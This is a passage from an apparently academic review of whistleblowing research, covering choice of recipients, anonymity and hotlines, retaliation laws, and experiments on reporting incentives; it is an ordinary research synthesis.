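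The result for education is harder to explain in this way. If reporting made people better informed, or more likely to remember their training, whistleblowers should have scored higher on education than silent witnesses, and they did not. But reverse causation could still explain the link between education and the internal route. Of the 359 external whistleblowers, 272 had also reported internally. Some of them had probably gone outside because their agency had let them down, and they may have rated the agency poorly on everything, including its training.

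Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, coded advisers' notes on 1,000 people who phoned Public Concern at Work, a British whistleblowing advice charity, in 2009 and 2010. Only 5% called before raising their concern with anyone, while 38% called after raising it once and 39% after raising it twice. The sample exaggerates this pattern, because people whose first report had worked had little reason to call. Even so, the pattern fits earlier interviews with more than 200 American whistleblowers, many of whom had come to whistleblowing "almost by accident", mentioning a problem to their manager and only later realising what they had started.

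So the objection is probably right about the first report, which usually requires no special knowledge. Awareness matters more when the first recipient does nothing, because the employee must then know of someone else to tell.

Training that reaches people before they see any wrongdoing would allow a better test. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) reports that federal law requires agencies to train staff in whistleblowers' rights, yet far too many employees in the 2010 survey said they had not received the training. If agencies provided the missing training at different times, researchers could compare reporting by witnesses before and after it. Studies of teaching don't always measure reporting. Miller and Shawver's *The Potential Impact of Education on Whistleblowing Behavior* (2016) found that an ethics course improved accounting students' understanding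 of how accountants manipulate information to commit fraud. That should help them notice fraud, a step that comes before deciding whom to tell.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, suggest that a lack of publicity may explain why some government whistleblower programmes started slowly, and recommend mandatory training about the office they propose. The federal results suggest that such training would redirect more reports from other channels than it would create. Redirecting reports could still be valuable if the office handles them better.

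### Successive attempts

In 132 of the 1,000 advice-line cases, the caller intended to report a concern but had not yet done so. Of the other 868 callers, 484 had raised their concern at least twice, 142 at least three times and 22 four times. The share of reports that went outside the organisation rose from 9% at the first attempt to 24% at the second, 36% at the third and 50% at the fourth, though the last figure represents only 11 people. Callers still made 81% of their 1,516 reports inside the organisation.

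Vandekerckhove and Phillips interpret this as a search for a more independent recipient each time, which is more specific than a move from inside the organisation to outside it. A compliance office is internal but more independent than a line manager, and many people try senior management or compliance before they consider a regulator. Of the 93 people whose last recipient was a regulator, only 18 had gone there first. The sequences support the "frustrated escalation" that Anvari described, but people also often gave managers more than one chance. Some returned to the same line manager, or went back to senior management after trying a specialist unit.

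In the 30 well-known cases that Beri and Baker collected, half of the first reports and more than 80% of the last went to outsiders. Cases from the advice line also moved towards outsiders, but only 9% started with them. Cases become famous partly because someone took them outside, so the advice-line figure is probably the better guide to how ordinary cases start.

The recipients people think of also depend on their rank. None of the 113 unskilled workers and only 2% of the 235 skilled workers went first to a specialist channel such as internal audit, compliance or a hotline, compared with 6% of managers. At the second attempt, 15% of professionals used one, against 2% of unskilled workers. The researchers suggest that many manual workers see every level of management as "the other side", so they do not see a hotline that leads back to management as an alternative. If so, better publicity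 for the hotline would not solve the problem.

### What the recipient can understand and find out

A report is useful only if the recipient can understand and verify it. Line managers usually know the work and can open the files, ask the staff and watch what happens. A regulator may have wider experience of the type of wrongdoing, but has to learn how the workplace operates and may need legal powers to see its records.

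A channel's rules also determine who has to find the evidence. Vandekerckhove and Phillips note that a grievance procedure, meant for personal complaints, makes the complainant prove the case, whereas a whistleblower is a witness who passes on information for someone else to investigate. Yet grievances were the most common choice at the third and fourth attempts, usually after the employer had retaliated. Having to prove the case probably discourages reports. Witnesses in the federal survey were less likely to report if they doubted their proof or the seriousness of the wrongdoing, and lack of evidence kept some of Brown's witnesses from reporting. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board accordingly urges managers to make clear that they want to hear reasonable suspicions and do not expect absolute proof.

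The advice-line cases roughly indicate which recipients were able to act. The researchers counted a result as positive if the wrongdoing stopped or the caller had high expectations of an investigation.

| Recipient | Chosen at first attempt | Chosen at second attempt | Positive after first attempt | Positive after second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 52% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Higher management | 22% | 33% | 20% | 13% |
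| Specialist channel | 4% | 10% | 38% | 31% |
| Grievance procedure | 4% | 14% | 8% | 13% |
| Regulator | 4% | 11% | 53% | 59% |
| Other outside body, such as a professional body | 3% | 11% | 64% | 53% |

People's first reports went least often to the recipients with the best results. This does not show that they chose badly. Someone whose line manager solved the problem would not have called the advice line, so the table leaves out most of the line managers' successes. The results for the last four recipients rest on only 14 to 32 cases each and mostly measure confidence. Of the 69 reports to regulators in the first three attempts, only two had stopped the wrongdoing by the time the caller last spoke to an adviser.

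Regulators appeared more likely to act when someone else had already heard the concern. Callers said the regulator had done nothing in 8 of 19 cases when it was the first to hear the concern, and in 5 of 18 when it was the third. A difference this small could easily be chance. If it is real, one possible reason is that a person who has already complained twice has dates, emails and evidence that managers knew, which a regulator would otherwise struggle to obtain.

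None of these figures separates expertise from authority or independence. In *Whistles as Loud as their Recipients?*, an undergraduate study, Rathke (2018) proposes a framework for comparing recipients. Rathke acknowledges that the framework leaves out what the recipient knows, and that this may be why it cannot explain exactly how recipients respond.

### Distance from the wrongdoer

Rathke applied the framework to two German cases. In one, a pharmacist in Bottrop secretly diluted patients' cancer medicines. An employee on the commercial side took the evidence to his own lawyer, who had no ties to the pharmacist and filed a complaint with the public prosecutor. The evidence included expense records and an unopened infusion bag, so an outsider with no knowledge of pharmacy had something to check. The authorities took five months to respond, but the practice ended.

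In the other case, tax investigators in Frankfurt complained that their office was obstructing their work. They first complained to the head of the office, who was responsible for the obstruction. The internal officials they approached next retaliated against the whistleblower and corrected nothing. Only outside recipients, including prosecutors, politicians and journalists, brought about change, and the state eventually dissolved the office. Two cases cannot show that distance made the difference, particularly as endangering cancer patients is more serious than obstructing tax audits and more likely to prompt any recipient to act.

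An organisation's structure affects how close employees' usual recipients are to a wrongdoer. King (1999), in *The Implications of an Organization's Structure on Whistleblowing*, sets out untested expectations for five structures. In a centralised company, where orders come from the top, King expects managers to ignore complaints and staff to report outside the company. In a matrix company, each employee has one boss for their speciality and another for their project. An employee can report one boss to the other, but either boss may pass the complaint to the other, and an employee who cannot tell who is responsible may report outside. Companies that rely on communication across departments have a similar problem if an employee's boss works in a distant unit. King expects more internal reporting where largely independent divisions have obvious contact points, or where business units and head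 office share decisions.

The evidence for the divisional case comes from King's earlier study of a hospital, where nurses reported serious incidents to their department's supervisor. If they went to the director of nursing, the director referred the matter back to that department. King treats this as an example of a clear channel, and it did keep reports internal. But it also returned every complaint to the people closest to the problem, which is dangerous if the supervisor is responsible for it. An organisation can therefore have a high rate of internal reporting even when it has chosen a poor recipient.

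Reporters' closeness to the wrongdoer matters too. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) combined 22 experiments on stated intentions. People were less willing to report a friend or someone they felt close to, by about 0.46 standard deviations, and more willing to report someone at their own level than a superior, by about 0.34. These effects often work against each other because people tend to befriend colleagues of the same rank. In the advice-line sample, the wrongdoer outranked the reporter in 72% of cases, so a recipient outside the chain of command is especially important.

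### Choosing between a manager and a regulator

Employees choosing between a line manager and a regulator weigh familiarity and access to evidence against independence. The manager is easy to reach and can probably understand the problem, but may have caused it or be protecting whoever did. The regulator has less reason to hide the problem, but the employee may not know how to approach the regulator, which may not be able to understand or check the report.

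In the illustrative model, this choice depends on how much the employee suspects the manager. Suppose that an uninvolved manager would fix half of all problems, an involved one would fix none, and the regulator would fix one in five. If only the chance of a fix matters, the employee should prefer the manager unless the chance that the manager is involved exceeds 60%. Now suppose that a fix is worth 100 to the employee, that an involved manager would retaliate 60% of the time, causing harm of 50, and that reporting to the regulator is safe. The threshold falls to about 38%. If working out how to use the regulator's channel takes extra effort equivalent to a loss of 10, the threshold rises to 50%. Making a regulator easier to use can therefore affect the choice of someone who already has some reason to distrust their manager, without affecting someone who has none.

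Several arrangements try to combine access with independence. King recommends an ombudsperson who sits outside the departments, investigates complaints and can go directly to the chief executive. That helps when a middle manager is at fault, but less when the chief executive is. Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies is meant to give independent people access they would otherwise lack. Vandekerckhove and Phillips think whistleblowing might work better if an outsider became involved earlier.

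Most people try the manager first and the regulator later, which seems an easy way to get the benefits of both. The main drawback is that the manager then knows who is complaining. Of the 66 people whose last recipient was a specialist channel, only 12 had gone there first, so in most cases a manager could probably guess who had prompted the investigation, even if the specialist unit kept the name secret.

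## Anonymity and confidentiality

A manager who has already heard a complaint can often guess who took it further. Anonymity and confidentiality both make this harder, so in the illustrative model they lower *i*, the chance that someone identifies the reporter. Only anonymity also protects the reporter from the recipient. However, a recipient who knows the reporter's name can phone with questions, as analysts do in some confidential aviation schemes, and can work out which details would identify the reporter to others.

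Confidentiality fails if the recipient breaks the promise, mentions the case to the wrong colleague or has to hand over the name. The US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), accepts anonymous reports through a lawyer. According to Pope and Lee (2012), in *Could the Dodd–Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act of 2010*, the law may still require the SEC to disclose the reporter's identity. They also quote a finding that in 82% of fraud cases where the whistleblower's name came out, the whistleblower had allegedly lost their job, quit or seen their duties change significantly.

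### How reporters get found out

Young (2015), in *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system*, explains why a telephone hotline offers weak anonymity. A colleague may recognise the caller's voice, the phone company keeps a record of numbers and times, and a mobile phone's signals can show where the caller was. Pay phones used to avoid some of these problems, but their number in the United States fell from 2.1 million in 1999 to 152,716 in 2014. Young thinks that even callers who bought a phone with cash, disguised their voice, took the battery out between calls and rang from places without cameras could not rely on staying anonymous.

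A web form doesn't capture the reporter's voice, but it can record the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. Young proposes Tor, a network that passes each message through three volunteers' computers in layers of encryption. Each computer receives only the addresses of the previous and next stops, so none has both the sender's address and the final recipient's. Attached files can also identify the reporter, because many contain hidden data such as the author's name. Young mentions an academic whose anonymous review of a paper could be traced through hidden data in a Word file.

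Jobinpicard and Doha's *Towards the Design of Effective Whistleblowing Systems* cites research which found that many systems still do not protect anonymity adequately, because of design flaws or careless users. For instance, someone who visits a secure website from a company laptop may leave a record on the laptop.

The contents of a report can identify the reporter even if the channel is perfectly anonymous. Company systems often log who opened, printed or copied a document, and an employer worried about leaks can give each reader a slightly different version. Some employers search hard for the source, as at least one AI company has. A manager who reads someone's emails every day may also recognise their phrases or punctuation. Reporters can disguise their style by rewriting the text, but it is much harder to hide that they knew something few other people did.

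Suppose an access log shows that eight people opened a document. Three of them objected to it in a meeting, and an unsigned report about it then reaches a regulator. If their manager thinks each objector is four times as likely to have written the report as each of the other five, each objector has a 4/17, or about 24%, chance of being the author, and each of the others has about a 6% chance. If the report also quotes a figure from a later draft that only one objector and two of the others opened, that objector's chance rises to 4/6, or about 67%.

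The manager can retaliate without being sure who made the report. Before the clue about the later draft, a manager who quietly passes over all three objectors for promotion has a 71% chance of punishing the reporter. At least two people who didn't report also suffer, and a reporter who likes them may see that as a reason to keep quiet.

The reporter can increase the number of possible suspects by leaving out the figure or waiting until more people have seen the document. But a vaguer report is harder to investigate and a delayed one may come too late, so lowering *i* this way also lowers *p*, the chance that the recipient fixes the problem.

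### Whether anonymous channels bring in more reports

*Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of whistleblowing intentions. Eleven compared anonymous channels with other channels. Five found that people were more willing to report anonymously, five found no link between anonymity and willingness to report, and one found that the seriousness of the wrongdoing mattered more than the channel.

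An experiment by Kaplan and Schultz, in *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts*, suggests a reason for the mixed results. They gave 90 evening MBA students, most of whom had years of work experience, three cases to read:

- A staff accountant finds that the division manager has counted an extra week's sales to meet a target. The manager admits it and refuses to change the figures.
- An assistant purchasing manager finds signs that the boss, who is on leave, has been paying fake suppliers.
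- A computer support worker overhears consultants describing test results as terrible, and the lead consultant then insists that they were great.

About half of the students could report to management or to the internal audit department, giving their names. The others could also use an anonymous hotline run by an independent company. The students rated how likely they would be to use each channel, from 1 to 7. The analysis covered the 73 students who correctly answered a question about the audit department.

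Adding the hotline reduced the average rating for reporting to management from 5.6 to 4.8, and for internal audit from 4.8 to about 4.0. The hotline averaged 4.1. Kaplan and Schultz concluded that it had lowered reporting intentions across all the channels. That would be a serious drawback, because US law has required listed companies to have such a hotline since 2002.

That does not follow from the averages. Suppose that without a hotline everyone rates management at 5. With one, half of the people rate the hotline at 7 and management at 2, and the other half do the opposite. Both channels now average 4.5, less than before, yet everyone is extremely likely to report to somebody. The experiment shows that a hotline draws some reports away from managers, but to measure its effect on overall reporting, the students would also have had to say how likely they were to report at all.

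Students who had all three channels slightly preferred the hotline to management when the boss was the culprit (4.6 against 4.0 in the accounting case, and 5.1 against 4.6 in the purchasing case). When the culprit was an outside consultant, they much preferred management (5.8 against 2.6). Anonymity seems to appeal most when the wrongdoer has power over the reporter.

The students also rated the personal cost of reporting from 1 to 9. It averaged 6.6 for a named report and 3.7 for an anonymous one, so they did not think anonymity removed the risk. The anonymous rating was higher in the accounting case (4.8) than in the purchasing case (3.4), though the ratings for named reports were about the same. The students may well have realised that the manager in the accounting case could easily guess who had written an unsigned report, because the accountant had already confronted the manager. The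 purchasing manager was away and did not know that anyone had noticed.

Other studies have found similar results, with exceptions. *Whistleblowing systems* (Scherbarth and Behringer, 2021), a review of 45 studies, describes a 2012 experiment in which Kaplan and three colleagues told 65 online MBA students how a previous report had turned out. Anonymity appeared to make the students more willing to report only if they thought that outcome was bad. Pope and Lee found no effect of an anonymous channel on the overall willingness of 97 part-time MBA students to report. In a third experiment, 190 people with auditing experience preferred talking to a mentor or partner over using an anonymous hotline, but the reason may be that a mentor is more familiar than a hotline, rather than the hotline's anonymity.

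Evidence from real companies is scarcer. Scherbarth and Behringer cite a study by Johansson and Carey of 231 listed Australian companies, which found that those with anonymous channels detected more fraud, but only among small companies. Perhaps small companies have fewer independent people to tell, so an anonymous channel adds more. Companies may also set up channels because they already have a fraud problem.

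### Safeguards and outside hotlines

US law leaves the design of an anonymous channel largely to each company's audit committee. In the survey behind the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program*, 41% of organisations ran their hotline entirely in-house, 11% outsourced it entirely, and most of the rest shared the work with an outside company. The usual argument for using an outside company is that its staff have no colleagues in the organisation to protect and cannot recognise a caller's voice.

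In *An examination of the effects of procedural safeguards on intentions*, Kaplan, Pany and colleagues tested procedural safeguards in two experiments with evening MBA students (91 of them, according to Scherbarth and Behringer). Strong safeguards in this research include outside administration, tight control over information and well-trained staff. Contrary to the usual advice, the students were more willing to report under weaker safeguards, and more willing to use a hotline that the company ran itself. A later study by Kaplan and others, with 171 accountants and managers, found that safeguards had no significant effect on willingness to report to a manager.

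Participants may have read elaborate precautions as a warning. Wainberg and Perreault tested this idea in 2016 with 68 people who had considerable auditing experience. Those who read a hotline policy promising protection from specific forms of retaliation were significantly less likely to report than those whose policy made no such promises. The researchers suggested that listing protections reminds people what could happen to them. In an article by Florida Atlantic University, Wainberg called the result "really counterintuitive", because a policy should put people at ease. Nicholls and colleagues wrongly list the experiment among studies that linked protective policies to greater willingness to report, which is a reason to treat tallies of studies with some caution.

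The name of a hotline may have a similar effect. In research by the consultancy Ethical Leadership Group, cited in the Journal of Accountancy, lines with names like "Hotline" or "Alert Line" got about four calls a year per 1,000 staff, while those with names like "Open Line" or "Help Line" got about 23. The consultancy thinks people assume the first kind is for emergencies. But many of the extra calls may be requests for advice rather than reports, and companies that choose a friendly name may be friendlier in other ways.

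Two experiments support outside hotlines in particular circumstances. In one, with 130 evening MBA students, an outside hotline helped make up for a company's poor handling of an earlier report. In the other, with 369 business undergraduates, outside administration made people in junior positions more willing to report, and reduced the tendency to hold back when others also knew about the problem. Employees who have seen their company treat someone badly therefore have a reason to want an outside hotline. Those who trust their company probably gain little from one and may find it remote.

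All of these experiments described a hotline that worked. For *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes contacted the hotlines of about 250 real companies with questions about accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Soltes found twelve kinds of obstacle, including companies redirecting calls. A regulator that checks only whether a company lists an anonymous hotline would miss these obstacles.

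Promises of confidentiality are harder to test from outside. Radical Compliance's *New Benchmark Data on Hotline Programs* reports that 49% of companies with strong confidentiality protections rated their hotline programme highly effective, compared with 29% of those without. The companies rated their own programmes, and a well-run company is likely to have both strong protections and an effective hotline.

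### What investigators make of unsigned reports

An investigator who receives an unsigned letter cannot ask what the writer saw, judge the writer's motives or check whether the writer was in a position to know, and the people accused cannot confront their accuser. Scherbarth and Behringer describe an experiment in which 84 audit executives at US companies judged anonymous allegations significantly less credible than signed ones. Jobinpicard and Doha report that Stubben and Welch found a similar difference in real hotline data. Managers were less likely to substantiate anonymous reports, even though these tended to contain more information about what the reporter had seen.

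Two-way systems let the investigator ask questions without learning who is answering. Typically the reporter opens a case on a website and receives a case number and a password. The investigator posts questions there, and the reporter logs in to answer them. The company can also use the site to tell the reporter what it did about the report, which is impossible with an unsigned letter.

Young proposed a stricter version that runs over Tor and strips hidden data from attached files. The system would not decrypt a report until every member of the investigation team had signed in, so no investigator could read it alone and shelve it. Investigators would allow a period of time for each reply rather than set an appointment, because a reporter who has to log in at a fixed time is easier to identify.

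Young then tested whether two-way messages make unsigned reports more credible. The 301 participants were compliance officers, fraud examiners, accountants and auditors. Each read messages in which an accountant at a fictional company said that the chief executive wanted to count about $2 million of the next year's sales in the current year. The accountant gave a name in half of the cases. The conversation also had five versions, which differed in how much the accountant disclosed and whether the accountant answered a request for more information. The participants rated the report's credibility from 0 to 100.

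| What the accountant sent | Unsigned | Signed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full account in one message | 72.7 | 78.3 | 5.6 |
| Half of the account, then no reply to a request for more | 64.7 | 80.5 | 15.8 |
| Full account, then a reply with nothing to add | 78.5 | 77.5 | −1.0 |
| Half of the account, then the rest on request | 73.8 | 81.0 | 7.2 |
| Half of the account, then a reply declining to add more | 71.9 | 76.9 | 5.0 |

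The gap averaged about 11 points in the first two rows, where the accountant sent only one message. It averaged about 4 in the other three, where the accountant replied, which is small enough to be due to chance. The average across all five versions is 6.5 points. Young reports an overall gap of more than 32 points, which is the sum of the five gaps.

The gap between signed and unsigned reports was clear with one-way messages and not with two-way ones, but the result is weaker than it sounds. Most of the one-way gap comes from the version in which the accountant ignored a question. By a rough calculation from the group averages, the difference between the one-way and two-way gaps falls a little short of the usual standard for statistical significance. An unsigned reporter who gave the missing half of the story when asked also faced a slightly larger gap than one who told the whole story at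 once. The safest conclusion is that silence after a question damages an unsigned report, though it did not damage a signed one.

Participants also decided how much of a $100,000 budget to spend on investigating, and allocated about $60,000 on average whether or not the report was signed. Young suggests that the alleged fraud was serious enough to deserve an investigation either way, or that investigators expected an anonymous case to need more work. A credibility gap may matter more for minor allegations or when several reports draw on the same budget, but the experiment tested neither situation.

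Two-way systems have their own risks. Each login is another chance for someone to notice the reporter, and the answer to an investigator's innocent question, such as which meeting the reporter attended, may reveal the detail that narrows eight suspects to one. Many reporters may also never log in again, which would leave them in the worst position in Young's table.

### Reasons to sign

Many people prefer to give their names. Kaplan and Schultz cite a survey of US federal employees in which 77% of whistleblowers had used a non-anonymous channel. Only 13% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's 30 well-known cases sought anonymity, though anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become well known.

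One reason is that the person may expect to be a suspect anyway. In the model, signing raises *i* to 1, so it reduces the danger only if it also makes retaliation less likely by enough to offset this. Publicity might do this, because an employer would have to explain sacking a whistleblower whom journalists are following. If retaliation follows identification 60% of the time, one of the three objectors in the earlier example, whom the manager would suspect with a probability of 24%, faces a risk of about 14% with an unsigned report. Signing would be safer only if publicity cut the chance of retaliation to below 14%. For somebody whom the manager would identify 90% of the time, a cut to below 54% would be enough. How far publicity deters employers is mostly guesswork, and it does little to prevent slow or deniable retaliation such as a missed promotion.

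Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove. An employee who sues for retaliation usually has to prove that the employer knew who made the report or, under some US laws, at least suspected it. If the manager sacks one of the objectors after an unsigned report, they can say that the dismissal was about performance and that nobody knew who had written to the regulator. A signed and dated report to the employer makes that knowledge easy to prove, though the employee still has to connect the report to the dismissal.

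Offering a financial reward can also make people more willing to reveal their identity when they report, as Pope and Lee found with their students.

A reporter can begin anonymously and sign later, but cannot become anonymous again after signing. This favours starting with an anonymous two-way system and waiting to see how the recipient behaves. The password also lets the reporter prove later that they made the original report, which an unsigned letter does not. It does not prove that the employer knew at the time who had made the report, so someone who expects to be dismissed soon may do better to sign at once.

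## Laws against retaliation, and rewards

Someone who signs a report gives up secrecy and needs some other protection. Laws against retaliation aim to stop the employer from punishing the reporter, or at least to penalise the employer for doing so. In the illustrative model, these laws lower *s*, the chance of retaliation, and *c*, the harm it does, while rewards raise the value of a successful report.

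### How the laws work

For example, Section 11(c) of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 forbids employers to punish workers who raise safety concerns, file complaints or take part in investigations by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator (Mondaq, *OSHA retaliation claims under Section 11(c)*). Most such laws protect reporters even if they turn out to be wrong. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) note in *Whistleblower Protection* that US law requires only a "reasonable belief" that wrongdoing took place, because requiring proof would keep people from coming forward.

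A manager who sacks someone for reporting normally gives another reason, and the employee can rarely prove the real one. Many laws therefore shift part of the burden of proof to the employer. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers US federal employees, the employee must show that the report contributed to the decision. The agency must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. Employees who win can get their jobs back, with lost wages and sometimes damages. These laws don't excuse the reporter's own mistakes, for which aviation safety schemes offer immunity.

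A law can encourage people to report only if they know about it beforehand. More than half of the Australian public servants in Brown's survey did not know whether whistleblowing legislation covered them. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, say that US employees are also often unaware of regulators' whistleblowing programmes. People who learn about the law late may also lose their claim, because section 11(c) gives them only 30 days to file.

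Those who do know the law may doubt that it works. According to figures that Mechtenberg and colleagues cite, OSHA decided 27,921 retaliation cases between 2006 and 2016 and dismissed 56% of them. Many of those claims may have been weak, but an employee deciding whether to report cannot easily tell. Winning can also take years. In October 2024, OSHA announced that a federal judge had ordered the railway CSX Transportation to reinstate two employees and pay $453,000 for illegally sacking them after they raised safety concerns in 2017. In Germany, several courts refused to reverse the dismissal of a geriatric nurse who had correctly reported her employer, and she won only at the European Court of Human Rights.

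The cost to the employee depends partly on who brings the case. Under section 11(c), the employee does not need a lawyer to start, and the complaint need not be in writing, but it must give the employee's full name. LexisNexis' *Whistleblower complaint response and defense strategies under Section 11(c)* explains that OSHA investigates and then decides whether to go to court on the employee's behalf. This saves the employee legal fees but leaves the decision to OSHA. Where the law lets employees sue for themselves, they have to find a lawyer and support themselves while they wait for the outcome.

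Suppose, with invented numbers, that retaliation would do an employee 50 units of harm, and that compensation would be worth 50 if it came at once but only 30 after years of waiting. If the employee thinks a claim has a 40% chance of success and would involve 8 units of fees and stress, the claim is worth 0.4 × 30 − 8 = 4, so the law lowers *c* from 50 to 46. For someone who has never heard of the law, *c* is still 50. The law may protect that person anyway by deterring the employer, but it won't affect their decision to report.

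The wording of a law can also affect where people report. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, the financial markets regulator. People who had told only their managers lost that protection, which gave them a reason to tell the SEC as well. *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, partly attributes that year's record number of tips to the ruling. But the SEC also made two of its largest awards ever that year, which may also have attracted tips.

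### The federal surveys

The longest series of figures on reporting under such a law comes from the US federal government. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 banned reprisals against federal whistleblowers. Surveys by the Merit Systems Protection Board then found that, among federal employees who had seen wrongdoing, the share who reported it rose from 26% in 1980 to 40% in 1983 and 48% in 1992.

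The timing of the rises matches the changes in the law poorly. The biggest rise came between 1980 and 1983, when the 1978 act was already in force. The next big change came in 1989, when an act gave independence to the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that protects federal whistleblowers, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. The rise was smaller over the nine-year period that includes this change. Employees may have taken a few years to hear about the 1978 act, but the surveys cover only federal staff, so there is no similar group without the law to compare them with.

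The rise could also reflect a change in what people saw. Suppose witnesses report 10% of minor cases and 50% of serious ones. If 60% of cases are minor, the overall reporting rate is 26%. If only 25% are minor, the rate is 40%, although nobody has become more willing to report. The amount of wrongdoing employees notice does change. Federal Times' *Blowing the whistle–still not easy* (2011) reports that 17.7% of those surveyed in 1992 had seen wrongdoing or had direct evidence of it, and that the share had fallen by more than a third by 2010.

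The rise may also have stopped. Dungan and colleagues' figures for 2010 give a reporting rate of 57%, but this excludes the 601 witnesses who had told only friends, co-workers and the like. Counting them as silent lowers the rate to 48%, the same as in 1992, though the two surveys may not have classified reports in the same way.

Surveys don't show that the law increased reporting by making it safer. Between 1992 and 2010, the share of reporters who said they had at least received a threat rose. In 2010, according to FedWeek's *Employees will blow whistle if management wants to hear it*, a third of those who thought someone had identified them as the source perceived threats or acts of reprisal. Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination* describes a later survey in which the share of employees who perceived reprisal for whistleblowing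 rose from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016. These increases may have occurred because the law helped people recognise reprisals or encouraged them to report riskier things.

### Making it cheaper to lose a job

A better test would use a change in how much retaliation harms some workers but not others, for reasons unrelated to wrongdoing. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used unemployment benefits, whose level each US state sets. A large increase in benefits doesn't make an employer less likely to sack a worker who reports, but the worker loses less income if sacked, so the increase lowers *c* and leaves *s* unchanged.

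After the benefit increases, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator about their own workplaces. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints cannot all have been groundless. The effects were concentrated in companies with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. This pattern is hard to explain by a general change in the state that coincided with the higher benefits, such as a new interest in workplace safety, because that should have affected well-run companies too.

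This is the strongest evidence in this section that fear of retaliation keeps people from reporting real problems. However, it concerns money rather than law, and the money arrives within weeks and without a court case. A law that promised the same sum after a seven-year dispute would probably do less. The result also may not apply to highly paid staff, because states cap the weekly benefit. An increase that matters a great deal to a warehouse worker would matter little to a senior engineer, who has more to fear from losing a reputation or valuable shares.

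### Weak claims and the investigator

Protection can also change how the recipient behaves. Mechtenberg and colleagues studied this in a laboratory, where, unlike in a real company, they could see all the wrongdoing, including what nobody reported. They recruited 600 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg, and put them in changing groups of four for 30 rounds. Each group had an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander who made no decisions. A round went as follows:

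1. The employer learns whether the employee is productive or unproductive, and chooses whether to misbehave. Misbehaving earns the employer 50 points and costs the bystander 70, or 50 if the prosecutor discovers it.
2. The employee decides whether to report the employer, both for the case of misbehaviour and for the case of none.
3. The prosecutor sees only whether there is a report, and chooses whether to investigate. An investigation always reveals the truth, and a guilty employer pays a fine of 60.
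4. The employer chooses whether to dismiss the employee, who then loses a wage of 40. A replacement produces 70 points, compared with 80 for a productive employee and 30 for an unproductive one.

An employer gains by dismissing an unproductive employee but loses by dismissing a productive one. When no law restrained them, employers dismissed about 30% of the productive employees who had reported them and only 1% of those who had not, which suggests that they were willing to take a loss for revenge.

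The researchers compared a workplace without protection with several kinds of law. One made it impossible to dismiss anyone who had reported. Another protected them only if an investigation confirmed the report.

| | No protection | Protection for every reporter | Protection only if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproductive employees who reported misbehaviour | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| Productive employees who reported misbehaviour | 64% | 89% | 80% |
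| Unproductive employees who reported falsely | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| Productive employees who reported falsely | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Prosecutors who investigated after a report | 93% | 65% | 79% |
| Employers who misbehaved, unproductive employee | 38% | 39% | 20% |
| Employers who misbehaved, productive employee | 42% | 56% | 46% |

Protecting every reporter produced many more true reports, but it also gave unproductive employees a reason to lie, since any report, true or false, saved their jobs. Some productive employees also lied, though they had little to fear, and those who always lied were more risk-averse than those who never did.

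The prosecutors' payoffs explain their response. If the employer was innocent, a prosecutor lost 20 points by investigating and nothing by ignoring the report. If the employer was guilty, the prosecutor lost 10 points by investigating and 20 by ignoring the report. Investigating therefore loses fewer points on average only if more than two-thirds of reports are true. Without protection, 71% of reports were true, compared with 58% when the law protected every reporter. At 58%, a prosecutor who cared only about points would have stopped investigating, but many continued, particularly those who had shared more money with a stranger in a separate game.

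Multiplying the average reporting and investigation rates gives a rough estimate of the overall effect. Without protection, employees reported about 70% of misbehaviour and prosecutors investigated 93% of reports, so about 65% of misbehaviour was reported and investigated. When the law protected every reporter, employees reported about 93% and prosecutors investigated 65% of reports, which gives about 60%. Protection brought in far more true reports, but slightly less misbehaviour was both reported and investigated. Employers did not behave better. Misbehaviour among employers with a productive employee rose from 42% to 56%, though the difference is not statistically significant.

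In the illustrative model, the law lowered *s* but also lowered *p*, through its effect on the recipient. The size of this side effect depends on the recipient's resources. If the recipient had lost 10 points instead of 20 by investigating an innocent employer, an investigation would have been worthwhile whenever more than half of reports were true, so 58% would have been enough. A regulator with plenty of investigators can therefore offer broad protection at less risk than one that is short of them.

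The laboratory experiment probably produced more false reports than a real workplace would. The students could lie without effort or risk, and a false report looked exactly like a true one, whereas a real employee has to invent a plausible story and may be questioned about it. Real laws also let an employer dismiss a reporter for poor performance if it can prove that this was the reason. But the students had no lasting relationship with the people they accused, and in real workplaces such relationships deter true reports as well as false ones.

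The researchers do not recommend protecting only reporters whose claims are confirmed, although this has better results in the table. A real investigation may take years, leaving the reporter unprotected in the meantime, and may wrongly clear the employer. In a version where investigations missed 30% of misbehaviour, slightly fewer employees reported and employers misbehaved more than when investigations were perfect.

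### Protection and cooperation at work

Another experiment in the same laboratory, with 147 students, also tested how protection affects working relationships. This time the investigator had no choice, and every report led to an investigation. A manager could embezzle 50 points, in which case a third person lost 90, and an employee could then file a complaint. Afterwards the manager could either take up to 30 points from the employee or entrust the employee with up to 60, which were tripled, and hope to get a good share back.

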